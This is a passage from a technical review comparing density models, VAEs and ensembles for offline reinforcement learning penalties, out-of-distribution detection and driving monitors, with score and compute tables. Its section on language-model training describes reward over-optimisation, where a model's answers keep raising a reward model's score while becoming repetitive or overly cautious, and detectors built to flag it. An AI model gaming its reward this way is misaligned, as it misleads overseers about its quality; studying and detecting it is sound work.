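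Medium-expert data come from two policies, which may tend to take different actions in the same state. Suppose half of the recorded actions are near −0.5 and half near 0.5, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51. It gives the actions 0 and 0.5 log densities of −0.25 and −0.73, while the true values are −11.1 and 0.69. A penalty based on this Gaussian therefore pushes the learned policy towards an action that neither original policy takes. A conditional VAE can represent both groups by decoding different latent values into different actions.

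The precision of the density estimate mattered less than the shape of the model. Extra latent samples did not help SPOT in a comparison of 1, 5 and 10 samples on the nine locomotion datasets, with three seeds per setting. Wu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison in the mazes.

The choice of λ was important. On walker2d's medium data, training failed with values of 0.05 and 0.1 because the constraint was too loose. Wu and colleagues tried up to six values per dataset, compared the trained policies by running them in the environment, and then retrained with the best value on ten new seeds. Using new seeds avoids reporting a lucky run, but the selection still relies on environment interaction that an offline agent would not have, which they list as a limitation.

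The separate penalty also makes it easy to continue training online by gradually reducing λ to a fifth of its initial value. After a million more steps in the mazes, SPOT's total rose from 367.8 to 569.0, while IQL's rose from 378.6 to 490.4.

### Penalising the value of the next action

SPOT leaves the critics' target alone. Rezaeifar and colleagues put the penalty into the target as well as the policy's objective, and they showed that its place in the target matters. An obvious way to reverse an exploration bonus b(s, a) is to subtract it from the recorded reward:

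r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

This accomplishes almost nothing offline. The pair (s, a) comes from the dataset, so its bonus is close to zero, and the maximum can still select an unfamiliar a′ at full value. The penalty has to apply to the next action:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

In the three-state example, stopping in state 1 is worth 2, the untried jump has an estimated value of 5, and recorded pairs have a penalty of about 0. Subtracting the penalty from recorded rewards leaves the values of the two forward steps at 4.5 and 4.05, however large the jump's penalty is. The table shows the results of subtracting the penalty from the next action's value instead.

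| Penalty on the jump | Penalised value of the jump | Forward from state 2 | Forward from state 1 | Choice in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.43 | forward (wrong) |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 | stop (right) |
| 6 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | stop (right) |

All three penalties correctly rank the jump as less familiar than the recorded pairs. But the smallest doesn't prevent the mistake, and with a penalty of 3 the agent would still jump if it started in state 3. A penalty for unfamiliarity therefore has to be large enough relative to the error in Q.

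The two placements would give the same policies if an algorithm could update every state-action pair exactly, including pairs missing from the data. This is why the reward penalty from Yu and colleagues works in the previous section's model-based methods. Their agent trains on imagined transitions, so unfamiliar pairs occur as current pairs, and the penalty lowers their reward.

Rezaeifar and colleagues use β times the squared reconstruction error of a conditional VAE as their bonus. Before training the agent with TD3, they checked the errors on walker2d's medium data. Uniformly random actions, actions shuffled between states and actions with added noise mostly had higher errors than recorded actions, and more noise gave higher errors. Random network distillation did poorly at separating the recorded actions from the others, though later work disputes this finding. The check did not include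 actions that a policy had optimised for high value and low error, which are the most likely to have a low reconstruction error despite being unlike the data.

They scaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 so that they could use the same β for several tasks. They then tried 25 combinations of weights for the policy's penalty and the critics' penalty, and chose one combination for all locomotion tasks and another for all tasks with a simulated hand. The table gives average scores over 12 datasets of each kind.

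| Tasks | Imitation | BCQ | CQL | VAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 25.0 | 40.4 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| Hand manipulation | 36.7 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 42.6 |

The VAE penalty roughly matched CQL, with no clear difference in either average. On the hand tasks, the VAE penalty scored within 0.3 points of zero on six of the 12 datasets, and its standard deviation across runs averaged 8.6 points per dataset. The two methods differed more on some individual datasets. The VAE penalty scored 86.1 on half-cheetah's medium-expert data, against 62.4 for CQL, but 84.9 on walker2d's, against 111.0. These results use an older version of D4RL than SPOT's do, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show which kind of penalty works better.

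### Penalties that stop at the edge of the support

SPOT's penalty still varies with density inside the support, where there is enough data to estimate values. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this keeps the policy on common but mediocre actions. Suppose that the behaviour policy chooses an action worth 1 90 per cent of the time and an action worth 1.5 the other 10 per cent. With λ = 0.5 and exact log probabilities, the common action scores 1 + 0.5 log 0.9 = 0.95, and the better one scores 1.5 + 0.5 log 0.1 = 0.35. The policy therefore prefers the common action, even though a large dataset would contain many examples of both.

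Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a grid in which the agent can move only right or down. They recorded a million steps from a behaviour policy that became less likely to choose the best action as it approached the goal. SPOT chose well where the best action was common but failed where a worse action was more common.

Their own method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), replaces the log density with a smooth step. The policy maximises

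Q(s, a) + λ sigmoid(k [log p(a|s) − log ε]),

where the sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1, ε is the density threshold and k sets the steepness. With a threshold of 0.05 and a steep step, both actions in the example receive nearly the same bonus of 0.5, and the policy picks the one worth 1.5.

A steep step makes the objective more sensitive to density errors near the threshold. If the model underestimates the log density of an action just inside the support by 0.5, SPOT's objective changes by 0.5λ, while the OSC objective can fall by almost λ. Gao and colleagues consider conditional VAEs too inaccurate for this, so they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from recorded actions given the state. They take the model's error in predicting the noise added to an action as an approximate negative log density.

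Gao and colleagues report a total score of 818.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 773.0 for SPOT. In the mazes, the totals were 374.3 and 359.6, a small difference given standard deviations of about 44 and 40. They also tested every combination of the two penalties and the two density models. SPOT's penalty worked better with the diffusion model than with a VAE on most datasets. The step penalty did poorly on many datasets with a VAE and worked best with the diffusion model. These results are only indirect evidence that the VAE's errors matter, because the experiments compare returns and don't check either model against a known density.

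### Staying near recorded actions without a density model

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to modelling the behaviour policy at all. They regard the support as the least restrictive constraint available to an offline agent, but estimating it requires an accurate model of action distributions that may have many dimensions and several peaks. Their alternative allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. For a recorded pair (s, a), the distance is

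ε exp(−αA(s, a)),

where the advantage A is the pair's value minus an estimate of the best value available in that state. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 has a radius of 0.27, while one with an advantage of 1 has a radius of 0.04. The search is therefore wide around poor actions, which leave room for improvement, and narrow around good ones.

Their algorithm, Adaptive Neighborhood-constrained Q learning (ANQ), resembles BCQ without the VAE:

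1. A network shifts each recorded action in a direction that raises Q, with a penalty on the size of the shift that stands in for the radius.
2. A state-value function V learns from the values of the shifted actions through a lopsided squared error, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. This moves V towards the best of those values.
3. The critic learns from the target r + γV(s′).
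4. The final policy imitates the shifted actions, giving more weight to those with higher values.

Mao and colleagues proved that, given enough recorded actions at a state, the neighbourhoods of radius ε around those actions approximate the support there. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of actions required grows as (2/ε) to the power of the number of action dimensions. Half-cheetah's actions have six dimensions, so halving the radius requires about 64 times as many actions. Most states in a continuous environment occur only once, so the theorem's conditions rarely hold at any one state. The method therefore depends on its networks generalising between similar states.

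ANQ outscored SPOT by 1,194.5 to 1,139.9 in total on 15 locomotion datasets, and by a wider margin, 441.6 to 359.6, in the mazes. On the nine locomotion datasets that the OSC experiments also used, ANQ's total was 808.2, slightly below OSC's 818.2. These totals come from separate experiments, so they give no reason to prefer either method on locomotion.

Mao and colleagues also tested the weakness they attribute to density models. When they mixed expert data with random data, ANQ's advantage over SPOT, CQL and IQL generally grew as the share of expert data fell. Its advantage over SPOT and IQL also grew as they discarded more of the maze datasets. Both results fit the claim that behaviour models perform worse when data are scarce or mixed. However, ANQ also learns its values differently from SPOT, so the density model may account for only part of the gap between them.

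### A density penalty for learning inside a model

The uncertainty penalties in model-based methods can treat randomness as ignorance. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, which uses data from patients on heart pumps. The agent must lower the pump's support, which has eight levels, while keeping the patient stable. Patients may also receive drugs or surgery that the data do not record, so their responses look random even in common situations.

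Tumay and colleagues use density to measure only how well the data cover a state-action pair. They also criticise earlier density-based methods, including SPOT, as unstable on real datasets that are small, noisy and high-dimensional. In place of a neural density model, they use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on each nearby recorded pair and averages the heights of the bumps at the pair in question. The penalty is

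u(s, a) = τ − log p(s, a),

where τ is a threshold set at a percentile of the data's log densities. As in the method from Yu and colleagues, the agent trains on imagined transitions, here from a learned model of patients, with the reward r − λu.

The penalty turns into a bonus in dense regions. If τ is −5, a pair with a log density of −8 loses 3λ, but one with a log density of −2 gains 3λ. This creates the same pull towards common actions that Gao and colleagues criticise in SPOT. Tumay and colleagues present the bonus as a way to let the policy make full use of the model where data are plentiful, but it weakens their guarantee. They proved that the real return is at least the penalised return minus

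(γcε₀ + B)/(1 − γ),

where c is the largest possible size of a return, ε₀ is the model error that remains even in dense regions, and B is λ times the discounted total of the bonus's size over the pairs that the policy visits. Setting negative values of u to zero would remove B.

The proof assumes that predictions get worse as data become rarer, specifically that the model's error is at most ε₀ plus a constant times the positive part of u. If ε₀ is small, this bound could fail when patients in a well-covered region respond abruptly to a small change in pump support.

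Kernel estimates also work less well in high dimensions, one of the conditions under which Tumay and colleagues say other density methods fail. If data fill a cube evenly, a box one-fifth as wide contains 4 per cent of the points in two dimensions but only about one in ten million in ten dimensions. The bumps then have to be either so wide that the estimate loses detail or so narrow that most new pairs appear unfamiliar.

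Tumay and colleagues report that their method achieved 28 per cent higher rewards and 82.6 per cent higher clinical scores than the offline baselines on real and synthetic datasets. The method also changes the reward to favour gradual reductions in support while the patient is stable, so the density penalty may not account for the whole gain. They measured the results in a simulation learned from patient data, and the simulation could be wrong about rarely tried pump levels.

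## Detecting unfamiliar situations after training

Unfamiliarity scores remain useful after training, when the policy is fixed and a separate detector scores each step as the agent acts. A high score can stop the agent, alert a person or hand control to a simpler fallback controller. Nothing optimises the policy against the score, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the detector's errors. However, false alarms accumulate over an episode. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal steps, independently of each other, an episode of 200 normal steps has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

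### Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

A deployed agent can reach states that it rarely saw in training (a state shift). Its environment can also start to respond differently to the same actions (a dynamics shift), for example because a motor has worn out.

Suppose that a cart has velocity s, the agent pushes it with force a, and in training the next velocity was s′ = s + a plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A worn motor now delivers half the force. The agent starts from rest and pushes with a = 1, as it often did in training. The pair (0, 1) is as common as ever, so any score that depends only on (s, a) stays the same. This applies to a VAE's density and to an ensemble's disagreement alike. But the cart now reaches a velocity of about 0.5 instead of 1, which is five standard deviations off. The difference appears in the last term of

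log p(s, a, s′) = log p(s, a) + log p(s′|s, a),

which falls by 12.5. A state shift lowers the first term.

A model of (s, a) may still detect the worn motor later, if the weaker pushes carry the cart into unfamiliar states, but this may never happen if the policy corrects for the fault. A model of (s, a, s′) can detect the fault at once, but only after the agent has acted, whereas a score for (s, a) can be used to block an action beforehand.

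### Disagreement between value estimates

The first ensemble-based detectors used the spread of Q-values, which depends only on (s, a). Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents to cross a small grid from left to right, then swapped the start and the goal. Their value network had ten output layers above shared hidden layers, and each output layer learned from a random fifth of the data. The variance between outputs fell during training in the original grid but stayed higher in the mirrored one. Dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units switched off, did not separate the two grids reliably.

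In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues added a threshold at the mean uncertainty on training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this would flag about 16 per cent of familiar inputs. They tested the detector on a spacecraft-landing task by moving the landing pad. The best version, which added random prior functions, reached an F1 score of 0.903 on the most altered task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm).

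Both papers rely on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the data. Neither compares the ensemble with a density model, and the 2019 paper leaves a comparison with generative models to future work.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ensembles with dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. They altered the physics of two tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong, keeping the versions in which the trained agent failed. They concluded that ensembles detected best overall, but the lead was uneven:

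- **Balancing a pole:** with a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993 and DropConnect's was 0.987. Averaged over five runs, the figures were 0.883 and 0.880.
- **Swinging up a pendulum:** dropout had the highest AUROC, 0.727, while the ensemble reached only 0.619.
- **Pong:** the ensemble scored up to 0.910 on blurred images, compared with 0.707 for DropConnect. On the mildest Gaussian noise in the results, DropConnect led by 0.699 to 0.647.

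The benchmark has no VAE or autoencoder baseline. The good results with altered physics don't contradict the cart example, because a much longer pole can soon reach states that the agent never saw.

### Disagreement and prediction error in a dynamics ensemble

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector that scores each transition once the next state is known. They trained agents with TD3 on four simulated tasks, recorded 50 normal episodes of each, and fitted five dynamics models to 90 per cent of the data. The detector draws 200 samples from each model's predicted distribution and measures their squared distances from the actual next state. The smallest distance worked best as the score, since one accurate prediction is enough to show that a transition fits normal behaviour.

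They tested it by changing body masses, distorting the agent's actions or applying outside forces partway through an episode. The table gives AUROCs for severe disturbances.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density under a mixture of Gaussians | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded (s, a, s′) | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
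| Dynamics ensemble, spread of predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Dynamics ensemble, prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The same five models detect changes much better through their errors than through their disagreement. Haider and colleagues suspect that the members confidently make the same wrong predictions. Another, simpler reason is that the models predict from (s, a) before the next state arrives, so their spread cannot respond directly to changed dynamics. The clearest case is CartPole, where the policy corrected the disturbances so well that it lost only 2 per cent of its reward, and both the spread and the distance between states detected them no better than chance.

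Disturbances of about 1 per cent had almost no effect on the agents' rewards, and the dynamics ensemble's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.58. Some density baselines fell well below 0.5 because normal episodes began with a short movement that was rare in the data.

A detector with a high AUROC still needs a threshold. When Haider and colleagues set it at the largest error in held-out normal data, the F1 score was 0.92 on CartPole but 0.60 on HalfCheetah. With the average error as the threshold, the scores were 0.62 and 0.83, respectively. HalfCheetah's episodes are longer, so its held-out data contained more extreme errors, which raised the maximum. The study's baselines did not include a VAE or autoencoder.

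### A conditional VAE for transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, use conditional VAEs to detect both kinds of shift. Their detector works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent in its training environment and fit five conditional VAEs, with different initial weights, to reproduce s′ given s.
2. Run the agent there for M more steps, record all five reconstruction errors at each step, and sort the resulting 5M errors.
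3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and use the error at position δ × 5M in the sorted list as the threshold.
4. After deployment, raise an alarm at any step where none of the five errors is below the threshold.

The action is not an input. With a fixed, deterministic policy, the state determines the action, so s and s′ are enough. But if the policy is random or changes later, a new action can look like a change in the environment.

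Reconstruction error also differs from the prediction error in the previous method. A dynamics model must predict s′ without seeing it, but the VAE's encoder receives s′ and can pass information about it to the decoder. A VAE with enough latent capacity might therefore reproduce even an impossible next state. The method depends on the VAEs reconstructing rare transitions worse than common ones, and the blind spots described earlier show that this is not guaranteed.

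Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on agents trained with an actor-critic algorithm. For each of four tasks, they ran 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with random changes to the actions, and 500 with altered physics, such as different gravity. They tested for state shift separately, within the unaltered environment. The next table compares the detector's AUROCs with those of two baselines, a dropout version of the value-based detector from 2020 and the dynamics ensemble from Haider and colleagues.

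| Task | State shift: VAEs | State shift: dropout | Dynamics shift: VAEs | Dynamics shift: dynamics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.648 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.691 |

The VAEs outscored the dynamics ensemble on every task, although the gap was under 0.03 on Ant and Pendulum. Other baselines did better on some kinds of change. DEXTER, a detector based on time-series features, led on randomly altered actions in three of the four tasks. The baseline in the state-shift columns is the dropout version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' detector, which they had already found unreliable, so those columns don't compare VAEs with an ensemble. The dropout detector's AUROC with altered physics ranged from 0.376 to 0.669, which also shows the weakness of scores based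 on (s, a).

Two features of the study make its results harder to interpret. First, the test for state shift compares common states that have predictable outcomes to rare states that have random ones, so a detector that measured only randomness could do well. Prashant and colleagues deliberately count random outcomes as out-of-distribution, which mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Second, the detector uses five VAEs, as many models as the dynamics ensemble, so its results are not evidence that one VAE can replace an ensemble.

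### What the guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues state that their threshold guarantees a true-positive rate (recall) of 1 − δ. They base this on conformal prediction, which derives guarantees from a new score's rank among calibration scores. This works if the new score comes from the same source as the calibration scores and is equally likely to take any rank among them.

The calibration data contain only normal transitions, so the ranks determine how often normal transitions cross the threshold. With δ = 0.05, about 95 per cent of normal errors lie above the threshold. Any conclusion about abnormal transitions requires the assumption that their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones. Under that assumption, a detector with a single VAE would flag at least 95 per cent of abnormal transitions, but it would also flag about 95 per cent of normal ones, so its guarantee is the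 same as that of an alarm that goes off at random on 95 per cent of steps.

Using five VAEs lowers the guaranteed recall to 75 per cent, because an alarm requires all five errors to reach the threshold and each VAE can miss a different 5 per cent of transitions. If the errors were independent and equally distributed, normal transitions would raise an alarm 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent of the time. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed recall brings many false alarms, and they use several VAEs to reduce the number.

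Setting δ to 0.95 would limit false alarms to about 5 per cent but, like the percentile thresholds described earlier, it would guarantee almost nothing about recall. The AUROCs in the table don't show whether this limit on false alarms holds, because they summarise performance over all thresholds.

### One world model instead of an ensemble

Some agents already contain a model that can detect unfamiliar situations. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the world model of DreamerV2, an agent that learns by practising on imagined transitions. The model combines an image autoencoder with a running summary of past observations and actions. At each step, it uses the summary to predict a distribution over the latent state, then updates that distribution when the new image arrives.

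The KL divergence from the updated distribution to the predicted one measures surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare this surprise with how much the image alone helps, so they don't have to tune a threshold. To measure that help, they take the KL divergence from the updated distribution to a blank estimate, made without the summary or the image, and subtract the divergence to an estimate made from the image alone. The detector raises an alarm if the surprise exceeds this difference. If the divergence is 10 to the blank estimate and 3 to the image-only estimate, the limit is 7 and a surprise of 2 is normal. If a change then raises the surprise to 9 and the image-only divergence to 4, while the blank divergence stays at 10, the limit drops to 6 and the detector raises an alarm.

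They compared this test with RIQN, a detector based on five networks that predict each feature of the next observation. The table shows results from Atari games and simulated robots.

| Measure | World model | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, Atari average | at most 0.01 | 0.308 |
| False-positive rate, robot average | at most 0.01 | 0.275 |
| AUROC, changed gravity in Seaquest | 0.949 | 0.390 |
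| AUROC, weak disturbance of a balanced pole | 0.799 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, low damping on a four-legged robot | 0.512 | 0.426 |

RIQN sometimes raised the alarm much sooner. It flagged the weak disturbance of the pole after about 6 steps on average, compared with 52 for the world model, but its false-positive rate on that task was 68 per cent. All the robot tasks used images instead of the usual positions and speeds, which may have put RIQN at a disadvantage because it scores every feature separately.

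Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a score based on reconstruction, which compares the images decoded from the predicted and updated latent states. Across 12 altered versions of Atari games, this score never had a higher AUROC than the KL test. Both scores come from the same autoencoder, so the result supports using latent information as well as reconstructions.

The world model still raised false alarms about things the agent had never needed to look at. In one maze, an agent that always walked from left to right never saw the back of a door during training. The detector later flagged that view as new, even though the maze had not changed. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

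### VAEs and ensembles as driving monitors

Studies of simulated cars compare VAEs with ensembles more directly, although the driving networks learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder to monitor the camera images. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal driving.

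*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with deep ensembles on 265 failures. SelfOracle's score was the reconstruction error of a VAE with two latent dimensions. The ensembles' score was the variance of the steering angles their networks output. For each method, Grewal and colleagues fitted a distribution to scores from normal sunny driving, set an alarm threshold at a high percentile and checked for alarms one to three seconds before each failure.

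The table gives precision, recall and F3 as percentages, averaged over the three warning times. F3 combines precision and recall but weights recall more heavily, because missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

| Cause of failure | VAE | 5 networks | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or lighting | 72 / 95 / 92 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Moderate rain, fog or snow | 44 / 84 / 76 | 91 / 89 / 89 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
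| Faulty driving network | 65 / 57 / 57 | 100 / 92 / 93 | 98 / 93 / 93 |
| Average | 60 / 79 / 75 | 78 / 94 / 90 | 96 / 94 / 94 |

The VAE beat the five-network ensemble in extreme conditions, where the images looked most unlike the training data. It did much worse when a faulty network drove on a normal sunny day. This may be because an image of the road from an awkward angle can be easy to reconstruct but hard to steer from. The VAE was also slower, taking 12.8 milliseconds per image against 2.5 for the five networks, because it has to reconstruct a whole image.

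These results favour ensembles, but they come from testing one small VAE with the score most prone to blind spots. Grewal and colleagues also report each method's results at the threshold that worked best for it, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

A monitor may not need access to a network's internal representation to predict the network's failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) trained monitors on labelled failures of a road-mapping network and a driving planner, neither of which learned by reinforcement learning. For the mapping network, a monitor that used only the network's outputs had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used its internal representation. For the planner, a monitor that used the planner's inputs and outputs had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used its internal representation.

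Results can also vary greatly between tasks. *ReAP* (2026) tested monitors on a real robot whose policy learned mainly by imitation, and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of a monitor's accuracy on failures and on successes. LogpZO, a density-based score, reached 0.893 for stacking plates but 0.632 for picking up cubes. ReAP's own monitor, which also predicts the consequences of actions, reached 0.900 for plates and 0.800 for cubes. The comparison did not include a VAE or a deep ensemble.

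An accurate alarm helps only if the response to it is better than letting the policy continue. In the driving experiments of *Centaur* (2025), switching to a fallback lowered the driving score no matter which uncertainty measure triggered the switch. The fallback drove so cautiously that detecting more failures made the score worse.

### Outliers in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models against the reward models described earlier, can use a similar alarm during training. After a while, the reward model's score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation. When this happens, the reward model is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

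*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for unusual answers in the latent space of a reward model. This model has the encoder and KL term of a VAE, but its decoder predicts human preferences instead of reconstructing the text. The encoder therefore keeps information about preferences and discards much of the rest, so an answer that is unusual only in the discarded information will not stand out.

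Their Cluster Separation Index compares the language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. It groups the later answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest earlier answer, multiplies each distance by the cluster's size, and adds the results. If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 1 and ten form another at distance 20, the index is 90 + 200 = 290. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index rose sharply between steps 600 and 700. The outliers were usually answers GPT-4 had labelled as over-optimised, for example because they were repetitive or excessively cautious.

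Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a test for each answer. The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the average earlier answer relative to the spread in each direction. If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and the test flags an answer when the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1 per cent. For two independent latent coordinates, measured in standard deviations from the average, the cut-off for the squared distance is 9.21. The test therefore accepts an answer at (2, 2), where the squared distance is 8, and flags one at (3, 2), where it is 13. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the problem is.

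The pattern held across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 again supplied the labels, so the evidence covers only the kinds of over-optimisation that GPT-4 could detect. The outliers did not appear in the same way in ordinary reward models, so the method needs the special latent space. According to the 2024 paper, its index also reacts with some delay and requires running the models on test prompts.

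Both papers compare their reward model with ensembles on the quality of the resulting language models, not on detection. In the 2024 tests on helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with InfoRM in 43.1 per cent of cases and those from the model trained with an ensemble in 23.8 per cent, and called the rest ties. An ensemble of InfoRM reward models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7 to 15.6 per cent, so the two approaches can complement each other.

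## Compute, accuracy and calibration compared

A VAE replaces many networks, but it can be much larger than any one of them. The compute it needs relative to an ensemble depends on the size of both, how long each trains and how often the agent queries them.

### Counting weights

In half-cheetah, a critic receives 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates and outputs one value. With two hidden layers of 256 units, it has

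24 × 256 + 257 × 256 + 257 = 72,193

weights, including one bias per unit.

Wu and colleagues based the VAE in SPOT on BCQ's code. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 750 units, and there are two latent coordinates for each action coordinate, or 12 in half-cheetah. The encoder has 599,274 weights and the decoder has 590,256, for a total of about 1.19 million, or about as many as 16 critics combined.

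*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAC-N uses up to 500 critics, EDAC up to 50, and RORL, a later method, up to 20. In the table, each critic is assumed to have 72,193 weights.

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| 2 critics, as in TD3 | 0.14 million |
| 10 critics | 0.72 million |
| SPOT's VAE | 1.19 million |
| 20 critics (RORL's largest) | 1.44 million |
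| 50 critics (EDAC's largest) | 3.61 million |
| 500 critics (SAC-N's largest) | 36.1 million |

By this count the VAE is larger than an ensemble of ten, and SPOT also trains two critics. This comparison depends heavily on layer width. With 256-unit layers, the same VAE would have 153,118 weights, about as many as two critics. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a narrower VAE works as well.

The VAE's weight count overstates its share of the training work, because its own training ends early. If a forward pass, passing gradients back to the input, and computing the gradients of the weights each count as one unit of work per weight, each critic in SAC-N needs about six units per weight at every update: one for the target, three for its own training and two for the policy's gradient. SPOT's VAE needs three units per weight at each of its 100,000 training updates. Its weights are then fixed,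 and it needs two units per weight at every second update, when the policy changes. Over a million updates, the VAE therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 3.6 critics.

### Measured training times

Wu and colleagues timed a million training steps on one type of GPU. Nikulin and colleagues timed a million steps of soft actor-critic with different numbers of critics, using another type of GPU and faster software. Both also timed TD3+BC, which adds a simple imitation penalty to TD3 and estimates no uncertainty, so its training time can serve as a common unit.

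| Timed by | Method | Minutes | Multiple of TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | TD3+BC | 118 | 1 |
| | PLAS | 185 | 1.57 |
| | SPOT | 205 | 1.74 |
| | BCQ | 325 | 2.75 |
| Nikulin and colleagues | TD3+BC | 11.2 | 1 |
| | 2 critics | 12.9 | 1.15 |
| | 10 critics | 20.5 | 1.83 |
| | 20 critics | 29.7 | 2.65 |
| | 100 critics | 97.3 | 8.69 |
| | 500 critics | 424.0 | 37.9 |

TD3+BC took ten times as long in one set of timings as in the other, so the minutes are not comparable between them. Measured in multiples of TD3+BC's time, SPOT takes about as long as an ensemble of ten critics, and BCQ about as long as an ensemble of twenty. This comparison is indirect, and the multiples could change if all the methods ran in the same software.

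The second set of training times is within about 7 per cent of 11 minutes plus 50 seconds per critic. Replacing ten critics with a VAE therefore saves almost no time, while replacing 500 could cut training time about twentyfold. By the same formula, EDAC with 50 critics would take 53 minutes, or 4.7 times as long as TD3+BC, not counting the extra time for its diversity penalty.

The saving could be greater with large networks. Nikulin and colleagues consider it infeasible to efficiently train even ten critics with 80 million weights each. A VAE can stay the same size when the critics are larger, although complex inputs such as images would require a larger encoder.

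Reported memory figures are less reliable. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists 250 megabytes for a new method built on IQL, 700 for SAC-N and 2,500 for EDAC. The last two are estimates and are hard to reconcile with the ensemble sizes. At four bytes per number, 500 critics with their gradients, optimiser averages and slowly updated copies occupy about 720 megabytes, and 50 critics occupy about 72.

### The cost of a query

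Once training ends, SPOT and SAC-N both run only the policy network, so neither SPOT's VAE nor SAC-N's ensemble slows the agent down. BCQ still has to generate and compare candidate actions at each step. In tests by Wu and colleagues, BCQ with 100 candidates per step took more than twice as long as SPOT to produce a 1,000-step half-cheetah episode.

For a monitor that scores every step, however, one ELBO takes about 1.19 million multiplications with SPOT's VAE, while five critics take 0.36 million. An importance-weighted estimate with 500 samples takes 296 million, equivalent to about 4,100 critics. A small ensemble can therefore need less compute, as it did in the driving tests described earlier.

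### Scores on the same datasets

The next table sums published scores on version 2 of D4RL's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for half-cheetah, hopper and walker2d. SAC-RND, from Nikulin and colleagues, uses random network distillation (RND), explained below. ReBRAC is a carefully tuned method with two critics but no density model or large ensemble. The ReBRAC scores come from *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024).

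| Method | Uncertainty signal | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | VAE density | 230.8 | 244.0 | 298.2 | 773.0 |
| ReBRAC | none | 250.1 | 226.4 | 319.7 | 796.2 |
| SAC-RND | RND error | 256.0 | 244.1 | 322.4 | 822.5 |
| SAC-N | ensemble | 255.7 | 244.4 | 333.9 | 834.0 |
| EDAC | ensemble | 260.0 | 249.4 | 331.7 | 841.1 |
| RORL | ensemble | 274.0 | 255.1 | 341.7 | 870.8 |

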